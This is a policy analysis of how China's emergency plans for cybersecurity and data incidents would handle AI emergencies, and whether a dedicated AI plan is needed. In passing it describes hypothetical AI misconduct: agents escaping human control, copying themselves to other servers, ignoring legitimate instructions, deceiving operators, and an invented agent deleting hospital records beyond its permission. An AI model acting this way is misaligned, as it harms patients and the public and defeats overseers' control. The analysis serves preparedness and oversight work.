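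In May 2025, the State Council published a white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era*. It describes the government's aims for emerging technologies as "agile governance, tiered management, and rapid, effective response", in Zhang and colleagues' translation. In the paragraph on AI, the government promises a system of supervision and assessment, and better protection across people, technology, equipment and management. The next paragraph, on biosecurity, refers to establishing and improving emergency plans (应急预案), but the AI paragraph does not.

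White papers rank below Party instructions in the Chinese system. They explain policy, and this one was for both domestic and international readers, according to China Brief's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*. It does not require any department to write an AI plan.

### Loss of control in the Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding, is the Chinese document that discusses AI catastrophe most directly. CNCERT developed version 2.0 with research institutes and companies and released it on 15 September 2025 (Jiang 2025, *New AI safety governance framework unveiled*). The CAC guided the work, and its announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes the framework as a technical document of TC260.

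Version 1.0 of the framework, from September 2024, already included an extreme scenario in which AI develops self-awareness and escapes human control. Version 2.0 added preventing loss of control as a governance principle. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the shift towards keeping AI under human control a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website. Wang wrote that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

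The framework also covers the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Together, these passages are much better evidence that people close to the regulator take catastrophic risks seriously than the Overall Plan's monitoring list is.

Some of the framework's technical measures would be useful in an emergency. Geopolitechs mentions kill switches, activity logs and ways of returning a model to an earlier version. The framework also grades risks by a system's setting, scale of use and level of intelligence, which helps a regulator decide beforehand which systems need the most attention. But emergency responders need a grade for the event itself, because that grade determines who takes command. The system's grade can't replace it, since a highly capable model can have a trivial failure and a simple one can shut down a hospital.

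### What officials committed to in 2026

In March 2026, Xi's wording appeared in the 15th Five-Year Plan, China's general programme for 2026–2030. The plan promotes risk management over the whole life of an AI system, including "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response", according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an analysis by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The previous five-year plan only briefly mentioned innovation in AI safety technology. But the only specific dangers listed in the new plan are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, so its drafters may have had much smaller emergencies in mind than those in the Governance Framework.

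Five-year plans have more practical force than white papers because they influence budgets and what officials work on. According to its introduction, the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (*中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要*) is meant to explain the state's strategic intentions, define the government's priorities and guide the conduct of others. A department that proposed an AI emergency plan could now cite the outline in support, but the outline does not specify which department should lead.

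A report from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also promised to speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. This is an administrative commitment, which *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* describes as only slightly more specific than the agency's brief reference the year before.

A law could create firmer duties, and the State Council's 2026 legislative agenda includes faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*. But an agenda only commits officials to drafting, and Zhang and colleagues note that the State Council had repeatedly indicated in earlier years that AI laws were on the way. In March, Concordia AI expected further additions to existing laws rather than an imminent general AI law. The October 2025 revision of the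 Cybersecurity Law, for example, had already added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on security oversight, which gives AI monitoring a basis in binding law.

Xi returned to the subject on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua's English summary of the speech, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), reported his demand that AI always remain under human control. The summary omits a phrase from Xinhua's full Chinese text in which Xi again asked for legal, monitoring, warning and emergency response systems. He added that the faster AI develops, the more promptly people must improve measures against loss of control.

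The conference chair's statement repeated the request for emergency response systems. In a passage about misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, it also described the threat that advanced AI could pose to finance, power, communications and transport, and proposed international mechanisms for crisis control and emergency response. A speech by Xi matters to Chinese officials even when the audience is international, but the chair's statement binds no government. On the same day, Chinese departments issued an action plan for international cooperation on AI. Its eight areas include governance, but Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) does not mention emergency planning.

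Political support for an AI emergency system had therefore grown since February 2025. But Xi's wording had barely changed in fifteen months, and none of these statements set out a division of duties.

### The emergency ministry has other priorities

At a press conference in October 2026, Song Yuanming, a vice minister of emergency management, presented AI as a way to develop better rescue equipment, according to Xinhua's *China steps up efforts to build stronger emergency response system* (2026). The State Council's 2026–2030 plan for China's emergency system does not appear to treat AI as a hazard. The reported priorities were natural disasters and workplace accidents.

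This could slow an AI plan down, because the MEM and other departments draw up the programme of national plans to be written. The ministry's silence doesn't mean it opposes an AI plan. Other bodies hold most of the technical responsibility for AI, and the ministry may be waiting for the CAC or MIIT to propose one.

Miao Wei, a former head of MIIT, made a more concrete proposal in the *People's Daily* around the time of the March 2026 political meetings. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, Miao called for an emergency management mechanism for AI security that would involve several departments and hold regular drills. This is close to what a special plan would provide. However, Miao now sits on the standing committee of China's top political advisory body, and can recommend the mechanism but not order any department to create it.

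## Which plans would govern an AI incident today?

As of 5 December 2026, no central body in China appears to have published or announced an emergency plan specifically for AI. The national programme of plan revisions for 2026 may include one, but its list does not seem to be public. Shanghai would probably respond fairly soon to a national AI plan, because the Shanghai Emergency Management Bureau has told the city's lead departments to adjust their revision schedules as national plans change.

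For now, officials would have to rely mainly on plans for cybersecurity and data incidents. The Cyberspace Administration of China has a national cybersecurity plan. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has one plan for the public internet and another for data security in industry, telecoms and radio. These plans overlap, so a single AI incident could fall under all three, but it is also possible that none would apply.

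### The CAC's 2017 plan

Governments at every level received the National Cybersecurity Incident Emergency Plan (国家网络安全事件应急预案) in early January 2017, and the CAC published it on its website on 27 June, according to *National Cybersecurity Emergency Response Plan Released Publicly* by USITO, a trade body for American technology companies in China. The plan implements the Cybersecurity Law's requirement to set up an emergency response mechanism. The CAC does not appear to have revised the plan since, even though the Overall Plan above it changed in 2025.

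The plan defines an incident as an event in which human action, a hardware or software fault, a natural disaster or something similar harms networks, information systems or the data in them, and has a negative effect on society. The China University of Mining and Technology repeats this definition in its own cybersecurity plan (中国矿业大学网络安全事件应急预案). No attack is required, so an AI agent that wiped a large database by mistake could count. But an AI failure that leaves every network, system and record intact does not meet the definition, however much harm it does elsewhere.

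Harmful content seems to fall under a different plan. Cangxi, a county in Sichuan, based its cybersecurity plan (苍溪县网络安全事件应急预案（试行）) on the national one and left the response to information content incidents to a separate special plan. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Emergency Response Plan of the Shanghai Municipality for Network Security Incidents* (2019) makes the same exception, and another for classified networks. So officials facing a wave of deepfakes would probably not start with the cybersecurity plan.

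The national plan has four levels of warning and response, according to Xinhua's *China introduces emergency cybersecurity plan* (2017). Digital Watch's *China introduces emergency plans for cybersecurity incidents* describes the top level as covering events such as the disabling of important information systems, or the loss of sensitive state information that could affect social stability. Reuters (2017) reported that the plan also requires departments to open international channels of communication when a security threat suddenly arises from abroad. That requirement could matter in an incident involving an AI system that runs on servers in several countries.

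The Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates the response, and the 2025 Overall Plan confirms this role. Shanghai's 2019 plan names the cyberspace commission of the city's Party committee as its leading body, so the chain of command in cybersecurity includes the Party as well as the government. The general requirement to hold exercises at least once every three years applies.

### Is it a special plan or a departmental plan?

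The 2017 plan is the closest precedent for an AI plan, but it does not fit neatly into either category. It resembles a special plan in that it has "national" in its title, was sent to governments at every level, and covers a type of event that involves several departments. An older Shanghai counterpart is called a special plan in its title (上海市网络与信息安全事件专项应急预案), but a city's label does not determine the rank of a national document.

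However, the CAC issued the plan itself, under its Party name at the time, the Office of the Central Leading Group for Cyberspace Affairs. That would normally make it a departmental plan, because a national special plan now needs the State Council's approval and is issued in the name of the State Council's General Office or a command body.

The CAC is an unusual department, though. In 2017 it was the office of a Party leading group that ranked above any ministry, and such a group is arguably close enough to a command body for its office to issue a special plan. The 2024 Measures also fit a Party office poorly, because they are a State Council document about plans by governments and their departments. The 2017 plan is probably best described as a special plan in function, issued through a Party channel.

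### MIIT's plan for the public internet

MIIT issued its plan for cybersecurity incidents on the public internet in November 2017. It is a departmental plan that applies the CAC's national plan to telecoms carriers, domain name services and internet companies, including industrial internet platforms.

The plan covers network interruptions, system breakdowns, data leaks and virus infections that cause or could cause serious harm to society and need a response from the telecoms authorities, according to USITO's *MIIT Issues Cybersecurity Emergency Response Plan for Public Internet*. This definition is wider than the CAC's in one respect, because it includes potential harm. But the only causes it names are attacks, intrusions and malicious programs, which are all hostile. The list ends with "others", so officials could add an AI developer's own faulty update, though it would be an awkward fit.

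According to the law firm CMS in *MIIT publishes the emergency response plan for cybersecurity incidents*, an emergency response office under the CAC and MIIT coordinates the work. The office, the local telecoms regulator or both choose one of four response levels. An incident is especially serious if, for example, users across the country cannot get online or more than 100 million users' information leaks. The threshold for leaks falls tenfold at each level, to 100,000 users for an ordinary incident.

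The authorities can then tell companies to filter traffic, patch vulnerabilities, close ports, switch to backup data or temporarily shut down the systems involved. A company that suffers a large leak must promptly notify the affected users. Companies also have to hold their own training and drills.

### MIIT's plan for data security incidents

MIIT's plan for data security incidents in industry and information technology (工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）) is newer and much more detailed. It is also a departmental plan, in force on a trial basis since 1 November 2024. It covers incidents in which someone tampers with, destroys, leaks, or illegally obtains or uses data, harming national security, the public interest or the lawful rights of a person or organisation. Other rules cover military data, state secrets and the defence technology industry.

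Who directs the response depends on the incident's grade. The ministry's leading group for cybersecurity and informatisation directs the response to an especially serious incident, under a national mechanism for coordinating data security. A standing body inside the ministry directs the response to a serious one, and the ministry's cybersecurity bureau handles that body's daily work. Local regulators take charge of relatively serious incidents, and the company deals with ordinary ones. In an especially serious incident, the company's legal representative or chief executive must personally form and lead a response team.

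Most of the grading criteria are numerical thresholds. An incident is especially serious if it causes a direct loss of one billion yuan, leaks the personal information of 100 million people or the sensitive personal information of ten million, or interrupts important telecoms networks or information systems for 24 hours or more. The thresholds for a relatively serious incident are 50 million yuan, one million people (or 100,000 for sensitive information) and eight hours. Each grade also covers other actual or potential harm of similar weight.

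A company that finds an incident must grade it and immediately report anything relatively serious or worse to the local regulator. If the regulator thinks the incident is serious or especially serious, it has 10 minutes from discovery to telephone the ministry and 30 minutes to report in writing. The standing body then has 20 minutes from discovery to telephone the leading group and 40 minutes to report in writing. These deadlines show how specific a departmental plan can be, and they are far tighter than any in the 2024 Measures.

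The plan requires regulators to hold regular exercises, though it doesn't say how often, and requires companies to take part and run their own. Companies that hold data classed as important or core are supposed to do more. In principle, MIIT reviews the plan once a year. Regulators can summon a company that does not follow the plan or, where the law allows, penalise it.

| | CAC cybersecurity plan | MIIT public internet plan | MIIT data security plan |
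|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2017 | 2017 | In force since November 2024, on trial |
| Rank | Special in function, but the CAC issued it | Departmental | Departmental |
| Harm it covers | To networks, systems or data, with a negative effect on society | Serious social harm, actual or potential, from outages, leaks and viruses | From the loss, leak or misuse of data |
| Who coordinates | CAC | An office under the CAC and MIIT | MIIT, local regulators or the company, depending on the grade |
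| Response levels | Four | Four | Four |
| Exercises | At least every three years under the 2024 Measures | The same minimum, plus company drills | The same minimum, plus regular exercises by regulators and companies |

### How an incident reaches the authorities

The CAC's reporting measures (国家网络安全事件报告管理办法) supply the plans with information. They took effect on 1 November 2025 and apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one, which includes AI companies with an online product. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an English translation, gives these deadlines for incidents that are relatively serious or worse:

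- An operator whose incident affects critical information infrastructure reports to the cybersecurity authority and the police within one hour.
- An organisation under a central government body reports to that body's cyberspace office within two hours.
- Everyone else, including most AI developers, reports to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours.

Sector regulators can impose additional requirements. Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm, notes that banks and other tightly regulated financial companies may have only one hour to report an incident, and that vulnerabilities in network products must be reported to MIIT's vulnerability platform within two days. The operator's incident report must describe the impact, the measures taken, the probable cause and what might happen next. If the operator cannot yet determine the cause or the likely course of events, it can send the basic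 facts first. A full analysis is due within 30 days after the incident ends.

The measures and the emergency plans use the same four grades, and the CAC has a central role in both. But nothing in the measures makes a report activate a plan. An official who receives a report still has to consult the plans, judge the severity and decide on a response.

Suppose hackers take the personal information of two million users from an AI chatbot company in Shanghai. The leak would count as relatively serious under all the published thresholds. The company would tell the police and MIIT's local regulator immediately, and the city's cyberspace office within four hours. The local regulator would take command under MIIT's data plan. Someone is responsible for each step, and the steps would be much the same for a company that didn't work on AI.

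The system is weaker when the harm is hard to measure, because the company makes the first assessment of severity. A developer that sees its agent behaving strangely on customers' machines may not know how many are affected or what the damage is worth. It could in good faith grade the incident as ordinary, in which case it would not have to report it under these measures. The rules also require operators to make their cybersecurity and maintenance contractors pass on news of incidents, but a company that only supplies an AI model may not count as either.

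### What happened with OpenClaw

The spread of OpenClaw in early 2026 came closest to testing these arrangements in practice. OpenClaw is an agent that can control a computer on a user's plain-language instructions, and major Chinese cloud platforms offered one-click installation.

On 10 March, a month after MIIT's first warning, CNCERT issued a risk alert that called the agent's default security settings "extremely fragile" (China Daily, 2026). An attacker who got in could take over the whole computer. TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026) lists stolen credentials, accidental deletion of data and malicious plug-ins among the dangers, and adds that researchers had already disclosed several medium- and high-severity vulnerabilities.

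*Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) reports that CNCERT said improper installation and use of OpenClaw had already caused serious security problems. The OECD's *Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China* (2026) refers to data leaks, hijacked systems and fraud, but its summary is AI-generated and does not establish the scale of the harm.

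By 12 March, MIIT's vulnerability database had followed with a list of six things to do and six to avoid (“六要六不要”建议), drawn up with agent providers, security companies and operators of vulnerability platforms. It covered office work, software development and maintenance, personal assistance and financial trading. Most of the risks were familiar, such as stolen passwords and attacks that spread through a company's internal network. For trading, however, MIIT's experts warned that in an extreme case an agent without a circuit breaker or emergency mechanism could get out of control and place orders repeatedly. They recommended human review and a circuit breaker for trading, and a second confirmation for important operations.

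A national research centre for industrial information security issued its own warning for factories (Huanqiu, *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报*, 2026). The centre feared that an agent on an operator's workstation could ignore legitimate instructions and issue wrong ones, stopping production lines, damaging equipment or causing a safety accident. It advised companies, as a rule, not to give OpenClaw system-level permissions, and never to connect it directly to an industrial control network.

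On 22 March, CNCERT and an industry body, the Cyberspace Security Association of China, jointly published guidelines on OpenClaw security risks for individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). Many OpenClaw installations were directly exposed to the internet at the time.

No agency appears to have announced activating an emergency plan. The form of the notices also suggests the agencies were giving technical advice. Under MIIT's data plan, a formal warning must include its colour level, when it starts and how quickly people must act. The advice from MIIT's database and the industrial centre's warning include none of these. They refer readers to security guidelines and software updates, not to an emergency plan.

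This was probably a reasonable choice. A vulnerability is not yet an incident under the CAC's definition, and the known harm seems to have been spread over many users, with no single user's losses obviously reaching the higher grades. But the episode therefore mostly tested the agencies' ability to publish advice. Nobody had to decide which ministry was in charge, order a cloud provider to disconnect thousands of agents, or settle a dispute about severity, so the episode provides little evidence of how the plans would work in a real AI emergency.

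### What the definitions cover and what they miss

The cybersecurity and data plans cover AI incidents well when they damage a computer system or its data. The table classifies some plausible events using the plans' definitions. These classifications are interpretations, since no official ruling on these cases appears to be public.

| AI event | Do the cybersecurity or data plans cover it? | What else might apply |
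|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a developer's model | Yes, if officials treat the model as data and the theft does harm | Criminal law |
| An agent deletes a company's production data by mistake | Yes under the CAC plan, if society feels the effect | The company's own plan |
| A faulty update takes down an AI service that hospitals use | Yes, probably as a system fault | Health plans, if patients suffer |
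| An agent copies itself to other servers | Yes if it breaks in or disrupts them, doubtful if it uses rented servers normally | No obvious plan |
| An agent floods a market with valid orders | Doubtful, because the systems work as intended | Financial plans |
| An agent gives wrong commands in a factory and causes an explosion | Only in part | Work-safety plans |
| Deepfakes spread panic | Probably not | A separate plan for content incidents |
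| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | No | Public health or police plans, once there is an outbreak or a known plot |
| Tests show that an unreleased model deceives its operators | No, because it has harmed nothing yet | No obvious plan |

If a new version of the Shanghai chatbot company's model gave two million users dangerously wrong medical advice, the company would have no clear duty to tell the cyberspace office within four hours. People might die, but no data would have leaked and every server would be running normally. Health officials might learn of the problem only when patients arrived in hospital, and would then have to work out that a chatbot was the common cause.

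Officials could stretch the definitions to cover an AI incident. The CAC's plan has a category for other cybersecurity incidents, and an AI model is an information system, so they could argue that a model which behaves dangerously has a fault. This is a plausible reading of "software defects", but the definition also requires harm to the network, the system or its data. A model that gives bad advice may not have damaged any of them, so a company could reasonably argue that it does not have to report the incident.

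The existing plans leave the largest gap before any harm has occurred. Both MIIT plans allow somewhat for potential harm, and officials can issue warnings under the data plan before an incident happens. But the plans are written for outages, leaks and misused data. If a developer discovered in testing that its model could help an amateur make a pathogen, no threshold would apply to the finding, because the published criteria are based on numbers of users, hours and yuan.

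Even where a plan applies, its standard measures may not suit an AI incident. Regulators could use MIIT's public internet plan to have a hosted AI service shut down, and that might well be enough. But if the developer had released the model for download, closing ports and filtering traffic would not affect copies people already had.

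## Should an AI plan be a special plan, a departmental plan or part of an existing one?

Officials who wanted to close the gaps in the cybersecurity and data plans would have four main options. They could write a new national special plan for AI. The CAC or MIIT could write a departmental plan, alone or with other departments. The CAC could add an AI chapter to the national cybersecurity plan. Or a department could put an AI scenario into a plan for very large disasters, which Article 14 of the 2024 Measures allows.

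The rules permit all four, so the choice depends mostly on how each would work in a real incident.

### An agent deletes hospital records

Suppose a company in Hangzhou, Zhejiang province, sells an AI agent that hospitals use to manage patient records, drug orders and beds. One night, after an update, the agent treats a routine instruction to clear expired files as permission to delete live records. It deletes them at thirty hospitals in Zhejiang, Anhui and Jiangxi, along with the backups it can reach. By morning, doctors cannot see patients' allergies or current medication. Several patients get the wrong drugs and are seriously harmed.

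The case is invented, but it resembles the failure that CNCERT warned OpenClaw users about in March 2026.

Under current plans, the CAC would coordinate the response to the lost data, and the National Health Commission would handle the medical side. The 2025 Overall Plan states that emergencies often overlap or trigger each other, and directs officials to analyse them case by case and respond to them as a whole. It does not specify who decides when the two responses conflict.

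The quickest way to protect the remaining data is to switch off the agent everywhere, but hundreds of other hospitals may be using it to order drugs and allocate beds. The Strategist likewise argued that Australian officials need to understand beforehand how restricting an AI system would affect the essential services that depend on it. The CAC would know more about the agent and the health commission more about the hospitals, and someone would have to decide within an hour or two whether to switch it off.

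It is also unclear where the event happened. The province where a serious event occurs normally directs the response, which could mean Zhejiang, where the company is, or any of the three provinces with injured patients. Zhejiang could order the company to suspend its service, but it could not tell a hospital in Anhui to go back to paper records. The three provinces could respond jointly. Otherwise, the central authorities would take command, as the level above the provinces.

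### A new national special plan

Under Article 9 of the 2024 Measures, a special plan involves the duties of several departments. The hospital case involves at least the CAC, the health commission and MIIT, and also the police if anyone suspects a crime, so on a plain reading it calls for a special plan.

However, the definition doesn't settle the matter. Almost every serious emergency involves several departments, and Article 25 lets departments jointly issue a plan that affects each other's duties. That provision would be pointless if every plan involving two departments had to be a special plan.

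Section 2.1 of the Overall Plan provides a better argument for a special plan. It says that central departments do the coordinating work for national command bodies in their fields, and it leaves their specific duties to "the relevant national special plans" (相关国家专项应急预案). The section does not mention departmental plans, although the Overall Plan does elsewhere, for example in the section on response levels. So if officials want to settle in advance what each department would do under a national command body for AI, the Overall Plan directs them to a special plan.

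In the hospital case, a special plan could name that command body, with the CAC as its coordinating office and the health commission, MIIT, the police and the MEM as members. The CAC would collect the facts, and the head of the command body would decide whether to switch off the agent. All the departments would have agreed to their tasks during drafting, and the State Council would have approved the plan. That approval also matters for the provinces, because a ministry has the same administrative rank as a province and can't normally give orders to a provincial government, but the State Council can.

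Without a special plan, the leadership could still set up a command body during the emergency, but its members would have to work out their roles while the hospitals waited.

The drafters of a special plan would still face a difficult choice over whether to measure severity by deleted records, hospitals out of action or injured patients. If they left injuries to the health plans, the response under the AI plan could stay at a low level while patients were dying.

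### A departmental plan

The CAC could write an AI plan alone and approve it at a meeting of its own leaders. In the hospital case, it could use the plan to direct the provincial cyberspace offices, and to set out how the Hangzhou company reports to them and how officials suspend its service. It could not use the plan to instruct hospitals on how to treat patients without records unless the health commission agreed to that part.

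MIIT could also write one. It regulates the telecoms industry, so it may be better able to reach the companies that host the agent, and its data security plan already sets reporting deadlines in minutes. But the Overall Plan makes the CAC responsible for coordinating data security incidents, so an MIIT plan would have to give the CAC a central role.

A joint plan issued by the CAC, MIIT and the health commission might handle this case as well as a special plan would. The three bodies would have agreed on their tasks in writing, and could have named the official who decides whether to switch off an agent that hospitals rely on. But the next failure might affect banks, railways or the power grid. For a joint plan to cover those too, the financial, transport and energy regulators would also have to agree to it, and it might take almost as long to write as a special plan. If the departments disagreed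 during an emergency about something the plan hadn't settled, none of them could overrule the others.

Under Article 9, a departmental plan must also build on the overall plan, the special plans and the department's own duties. Without a special plan for AI, the CAC would have to rely mainly on its duties in cybersecurity, data security and information security. These duties cover deleted records well, but they don't clearly cover a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

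Departments still write new plans for their own fields. In September 2026, the National Archives Administration issued a plan for accidents that damage archives, the first national departmental plan from China's archives authorities, according to Xinhua. Its four grades depend on the value and number of the archives lost. A small archive could lose everything without reaching a numerical threshold, so officials can also grade an accident by the share of the collection destroyed, or by how precious or important the lost items were and how the public was affected. Drafters of an AI plan could borrow this method, because a county hospital that loses all its records is in more trouble than a large city hospital that loses the same number.

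The archives administration had an easier job in one respect, however, because nobody disputes which department is responsible for archives.

### An AI chapter in the cybersecurity plan

This option suits the hospital case, because the national cybersecurity plan already covers a software fault that destroys data and harms the public. The CAC would lead, and the provincial cyberspace offices would already know the procedure. A new chapter could add steps specific to AI, such as withdrawing an agent's permissions, restoring an earlier version and checking what else the agent did before anyone noticed the fault.

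If the agent had left every record intact but put patients in the wrong order for urgent surgery, the plan would probably not apply. To cover such a case, the CAC would have to widen the definition of an incident as well as add a chapter. The cybersecurity plan would then cover events that harmed no network, system or data, and officials in other departments might not think to consult it.

The Strategist's point that cyber arrangements may bring in the wrong people applies here too. It said that most of the people needed to diagnose an AI incident, including developers, data centre operators and safety researchers, are not familiar with the emergency management system. This argument is partly about Australia, and the CAC already regulates AI companies. A chapter could also list these people. But in the hospital case, the CAC would also need doctors and hospital managers, whom a cybersecurity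 plan is unlikely to include in its command structure.

The medical response would therefore run separately under health plans. This could cause problems even when the responses are ending, because under the Overall Plan the body that starts a response also ends it. The CAC could declare the cybersecurity incident over once the company had restored the data, while hospitals were still tracing patients who had received the wrong drugs.

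### An AI scenario in a plan for very large disasters

A plan under Article 14 could reasonably cover an AI system that escaped its operators' control and disabled power and communications in several provinces. The hospital case would not qualify, because thirty hospitals without records are a serious problem but not a disaster on that scale.

The article has no threshold for a "very large disaster". An official who tried to use such a plan in the hospital case would first have to argue that it applied, which would take time.

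The plan also coordinates the response only within the sector of the department, or the area of the large city, that wrote it. Hangzhou, with more than ten million residents, could write one, but it would not bind hospitals in Anhui. A CAC plan would not by itself bind the health commission.

This option would be more useful as a supplement, because drafters would still need another plan for ordinary AI emergencies. *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (2025), by Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, argues that designers of AI safeguards should treat an AI "Chernobyl" as certain rather than unlikely. Weng proposes physical cut-off devices that work independently of the AI system, and simple offline versions of important systems that could keep water and electricity running. Drafters could test a catastrophe plan against Weng's scenario by asking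 who would operate the cut-off and what would fail once it was used.

### Speed and visibility

The estimates of speed in this table are only inferences from the number of bodies involved.

| | Special plan | Departmental plan | Chapter in the cybersecurity plan | Very large disaster plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | State Council, after the MEM checks its fit | The department or departments that issue it | Uncertain, because the 2017 plan's rank is uncertain | The government or one of its departments |
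| Likely time to write | Longest | Shortest for one department, longer for a joint plan | Medium | Short if one department approves it |
| Changing who commands or how to grade events | Full procedure again, up to the State Council | Full procedure again, within the department or departments | Full procedure again, by whichever route applies | Similar to a special or departmental plan |
| Visibility | High, with AI in the title | High, with AI in the title | Lower, inside a longer plan | Probably lowest |
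| Fit with other plans | Compulsory MEM check | The departments arrange it themselves | Good for cyber incidents, poor for others | Leaves out smaller events |

The general rule on publication is the same for all these options, but an AI company or a hospital would find a plan with AI in its title more easily than a chapter in a cybersecurity plan. Officials might also have more reason to keep a catastrophe plan secret, since it could reveal which systems' loss would harm the country most.

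Adding an AI chapter to the 2017 plan might not save much time. If officials treat that plan as a special plan, the MEM would have to check the chapter and the State Council would have to approve it, so the CAC might as well ask for a separate AI plan.

### Who would lead?

The CAC is the obvious candidate because it already coordinates the three types of incident closest to AI. Chongqing's 2026 overall plan assigns the same three types to the city's cyberspace office, according to Phoenix's Chongqing site. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes the CAC as China's lead AI regulator.

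The CAC can also act against AI services on a large scale. People's Daily Online's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that, in one national campaign, cyberspace authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar content and violations of minors' rights, so it shows that the CAC can make companies obey but is little evidence of whether it could manage a system failing in thirty hospitals.

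The CAC's technical work is closer to the hospital case. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the committee and its partners drew up under the CAC's guidance, has an annex on managing the risks of agents. It warns in its preface that risks in cyberspace are spreading to the physical world as AI moves from answering questions to carrying out tasks. This supports the CAC's claim to expertise, but it is also a reason to involve other departments, because the CAC does not run emergency services.

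MIIT has a competing claim. It guided an action plan on international AI ethics, released in July 2026, that includes risk prevention. It will work with international organisations to carry the plan out, as Xinhua reported in *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance*. In late 2024 MIIT also set up a technical committee for AI standards, with a working group on safety and governance, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). China therefore has two groups writing AI safety standards, one in MIIT's committee and one in TC260.

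The choice could affect which dangers the plan covers. Concordia AI reported that in November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under MIIT, ranked loss of control of very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority. The think tank judged the potential harm very high but the near-term likelihood low, and it recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It does not speak for MIIT and may have changed its view since. But if MIIT led the drafting and used this ranking, leaked data might get more space in the plan than an agent that copies itself.

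The security agencies are also interested. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for China to quickly set up a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His call is not a claim to lead the emergency response, but the ministry would probably expect a role if a foreign government might be behind an incident.

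On 28 February 2025, a Politburo study session placed AI risks under "public security", in Concordia AI's translation. The heading also covered disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drug safety and cybersecurity, so it was much broader than the legal category of public-security events that the Ministry of Public Security handles. Placing AI risks under it therefore does not necessarily put the police in charge of them.

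Alternatively, the regulator of the affected sector could lead, with technical help from the CAC. The health commission would take charge in the hospital case, which makes sense because the patients are the most urgent problem. But the same agent might also be deleting records at schools and banks, and officials might not know that on the first morning. A permanent lead department could start work before anyone knew which sectors were affected, and hand over particular tasks later.

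### Objections to a special plan

One objection to an AI special plan is that China already has enough overlapping plans. Section 5.2 of the Overall Plan requires officials to prevent overlaps and contradictions between plans, and an AI special plan would overlap with those for cybersecurity, health, finance and workplace accidents. In the hospital case, a duty officer might find that three plans apply and waste time choosing between them.

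The overlap arises mainly because people use AI in every sector, so the other options would have the same problem. The special plan is the only one of the four that the 2024 Measures always require the MEM to check for fit before approval.

Drafters could also reduce the overlap by writing the AI plan around a support task. Article 11 covers plans that support the response to other emergencies, for example with communications, transport or medical rescue. These plans concentrate on who is in command, what resources exist and how to call on them. An AI support plan could set out which engineers, cloud companies and procedures to use to stop an agent and restore its data, while the health commission led the overall response under its own plan. Article 11 doesn't list AI among these functions, but the list is open-ended. But a support plan depends on another plan, so it would be of little use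 if an agent had escaped its operator's control but hadn't yet harmed any particular sector.

A second objection is that nobody has decided which department would lead on AI, and the Overall Plan does not name one. Officials would have to choose one before they could start on the plan that is supposed to set out its role. The plan could stall if the CAC and MIIT both wanted the job, or if neither did.

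The State Council can settle who leads by assigning the AI plan to the CAC or another body when it approves the national programme of plans to write. The CAC is the easy default because of its existing duties. A dispute over who leads would matter more during an emergency than during drafting, which is a reason to start early. If the State Council is not ready to choose, a single department could publish its own plan first.

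The lack of past cases is a harder objection to answer. Drafters are required to analyse past cases, but there have been so few AI emergencies that they might prepare for the wrong failures in a plan that carries the State Council's authority.

Drafters could combine the constructed scenarios that Article 21 allows with real events that resemble parts of an AI emergency. Hospitals have often lost their computer systems to ordinary faults and criminals, and their experience of working on paper would be useful whatever caused the loss. The OpenClaw warnings provide some evidence of how agents go wrong. Drafters would learn little from either about a model that hides its behaviour from its operators. A special plan should therefore probably set out firmly who commands and who reports, and leave the technical instructions to handbooks that engineers can change more easily.

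The objection also applies to the other options, because Article 21 covers all emergency plans. It is a better reason for keeping the first AI plan short than for choosing a lower-level plan.

### Who has proposed what?

No one appears to have publicly proposed an AI special plan or departmental plan by name. Miao Wei, the former head of MIIT, came closest when he called for a cross-departmental emergency mechanism in March 2026. The Strategist proposes a dedicated AI crisis plan, but for Australia.

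According to Concordia AI, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, described China's AI rules as fragmented, with poor coordination and unclear authority, and argued that the State Council should have a legal "safety valve". This would let it temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou did not propose an emergency plan, but the idea would fit a special plan better than a departmental one, because the State Council would hold the power and could set out in the plan who advises it and how quickly.

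A similar proposal from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, would give UK ministers emergency powers over AI companies, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In a crisis, ministers could demand information from a company, tell it what to do and, as a further step, limit the use of its models. Both proposals concern new legal powers, which a Chinese plan can't safely create at any level.

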